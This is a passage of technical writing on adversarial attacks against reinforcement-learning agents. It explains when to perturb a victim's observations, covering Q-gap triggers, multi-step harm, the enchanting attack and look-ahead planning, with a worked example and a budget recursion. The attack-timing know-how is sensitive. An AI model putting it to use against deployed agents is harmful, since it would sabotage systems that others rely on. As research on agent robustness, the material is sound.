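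An attacker could therefore use a score that fades more slowly. But two actions can have different return distributions because one is riskier, even if their average returns are the same. Rescaling doesn't resolve this. Dividing by h preserves the difference in averages, but the variance grows without limit as h approaches zero, so estimating the average takes more and more data. Dividing by √h keeps the spread stable, but the difference in averages still disappears.

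Wiltzer and colleagues measured the problem in simulated option trading with 35 decisions per second. In the starting state, one of the two actions ended the episode with a return of 0, the lowest possible. A standard distributional agent learned such similar return distributions for the two actions that it had difficulty telling them apart, while an agent trained with the √h rescaling identified the worse one. An attack trigger based on the standard agent's distributions could therefore miss a step where one action forfeits all later gains. With such poor estimates, the agent may also choose that action without an attack.

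### Harm that takes more than one mistake

An accurate Q-gap can still lead the attacker to miss the best opportunity, because it is calculated as if the victim acts normally after one wrong action. Suppose the victim starts in state A, where the right move ends the episode with a return of 10 and the wrong move leads to state B. In B, the right move gives a total return of 9.9 and the wrong move gives 0. The Q-gap at A is only 0.1, although forcing the wrong move in both states would reduce the return from 10 to 0.

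| Attacks | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| At A only | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| At A and then B | 0 | 10 |

The Q-gap is 0.1 at A and 9.9 at B. With a threshold of β = 1, the rule doesn't trigger an attack at A. The victim makes the right move there, never reaches B, and keeps its full return of 10, although attacks at both A and B would have reduced that return to 0.

In this example, attacking at random does better than the rule. An attacker who perturbs each step with probability 0.5 reduces the return by 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 9.9, or about 2.5 on average. Setting β from clean episodes doesn't help identify B, because B never occurs in them. With β = 0.1, the trigger would fire at both A and B, but also at any other step with a gap of at least 0.1. A longer episode may have hundreds of those steps, and most may not lead to a dangerous state.

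A simple improvement is to attack a few low-score steps at random and use the trigger for the rest. If the attacker perturbs A 10% of the time and the trigger fires at B whenever the victim gets there, the average loss is 1.0. Attacking both steps at random 10% of the time would reduce the average return by only 0.11. But in a long episode, most of the random attacks on low-score steps would be wasted.

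Real tasks can have the same structure as this invented example. In Pong, Sun and colleagues had to force at least two wrong actions to make the paddle miss the ball. Their look-ahead method fixes the problem more thoroughly because it simulates whole sequences of attacks. In the example, with two actions per state, it would find the loss of 10 by comparing only four two-step sequences. However, the method needs an accurate model of the environment and a measure of damage for each task, and a two-step search can miss harm that takes three steps.

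Lin and colleagues had already combined planning with perturbations in a second method from 2017, the enchanting attack, which steers the victim to a target state the attacker chooses. A network predicts the screen images that a given sequence of actions would produce. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, and samples again around those. It then perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence, and replans from the next screen.

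In three of the five games, the victim reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. The method was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies are hard to predict. An attacker who chose B as the target would attack at A even though the gap there is small. But the method perturbs every step on the way, and the attacker has to know in advance which states are dangerous. Sun and colleagues also argue that it is difficult to predict and control the victim over a long period.

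How much an attack at A is worth depends on how many attacks the attacker has left. Suppose every perturbation succeeds and the environment involves no chance. Let W_k(s) be the lowest return the attacker can force from state s with k attacks left. Without discounting,

W_k(s) = min{ r + W_k(s′), minₐ [rₐ + W_{k−1}(sₐ)] },

where r and s′ are the reward and next state after the victim's normal action, and rₐ and sₐ are those after a forced action a. With no attacks left, W₀(s) = V(s). In state A, W₁ is 9.9 and W₂ is 0, so an attack there is worth 0.1 to an attacker with one perturbation and 10 to an attacker with two. The victim's network gives the same Q-gap in both cases. A learned scheduler that receives the number of remaining attacks as an input can approximate W_k, but it has to reach states like B often enough in training to discover what a second mistake costs there.
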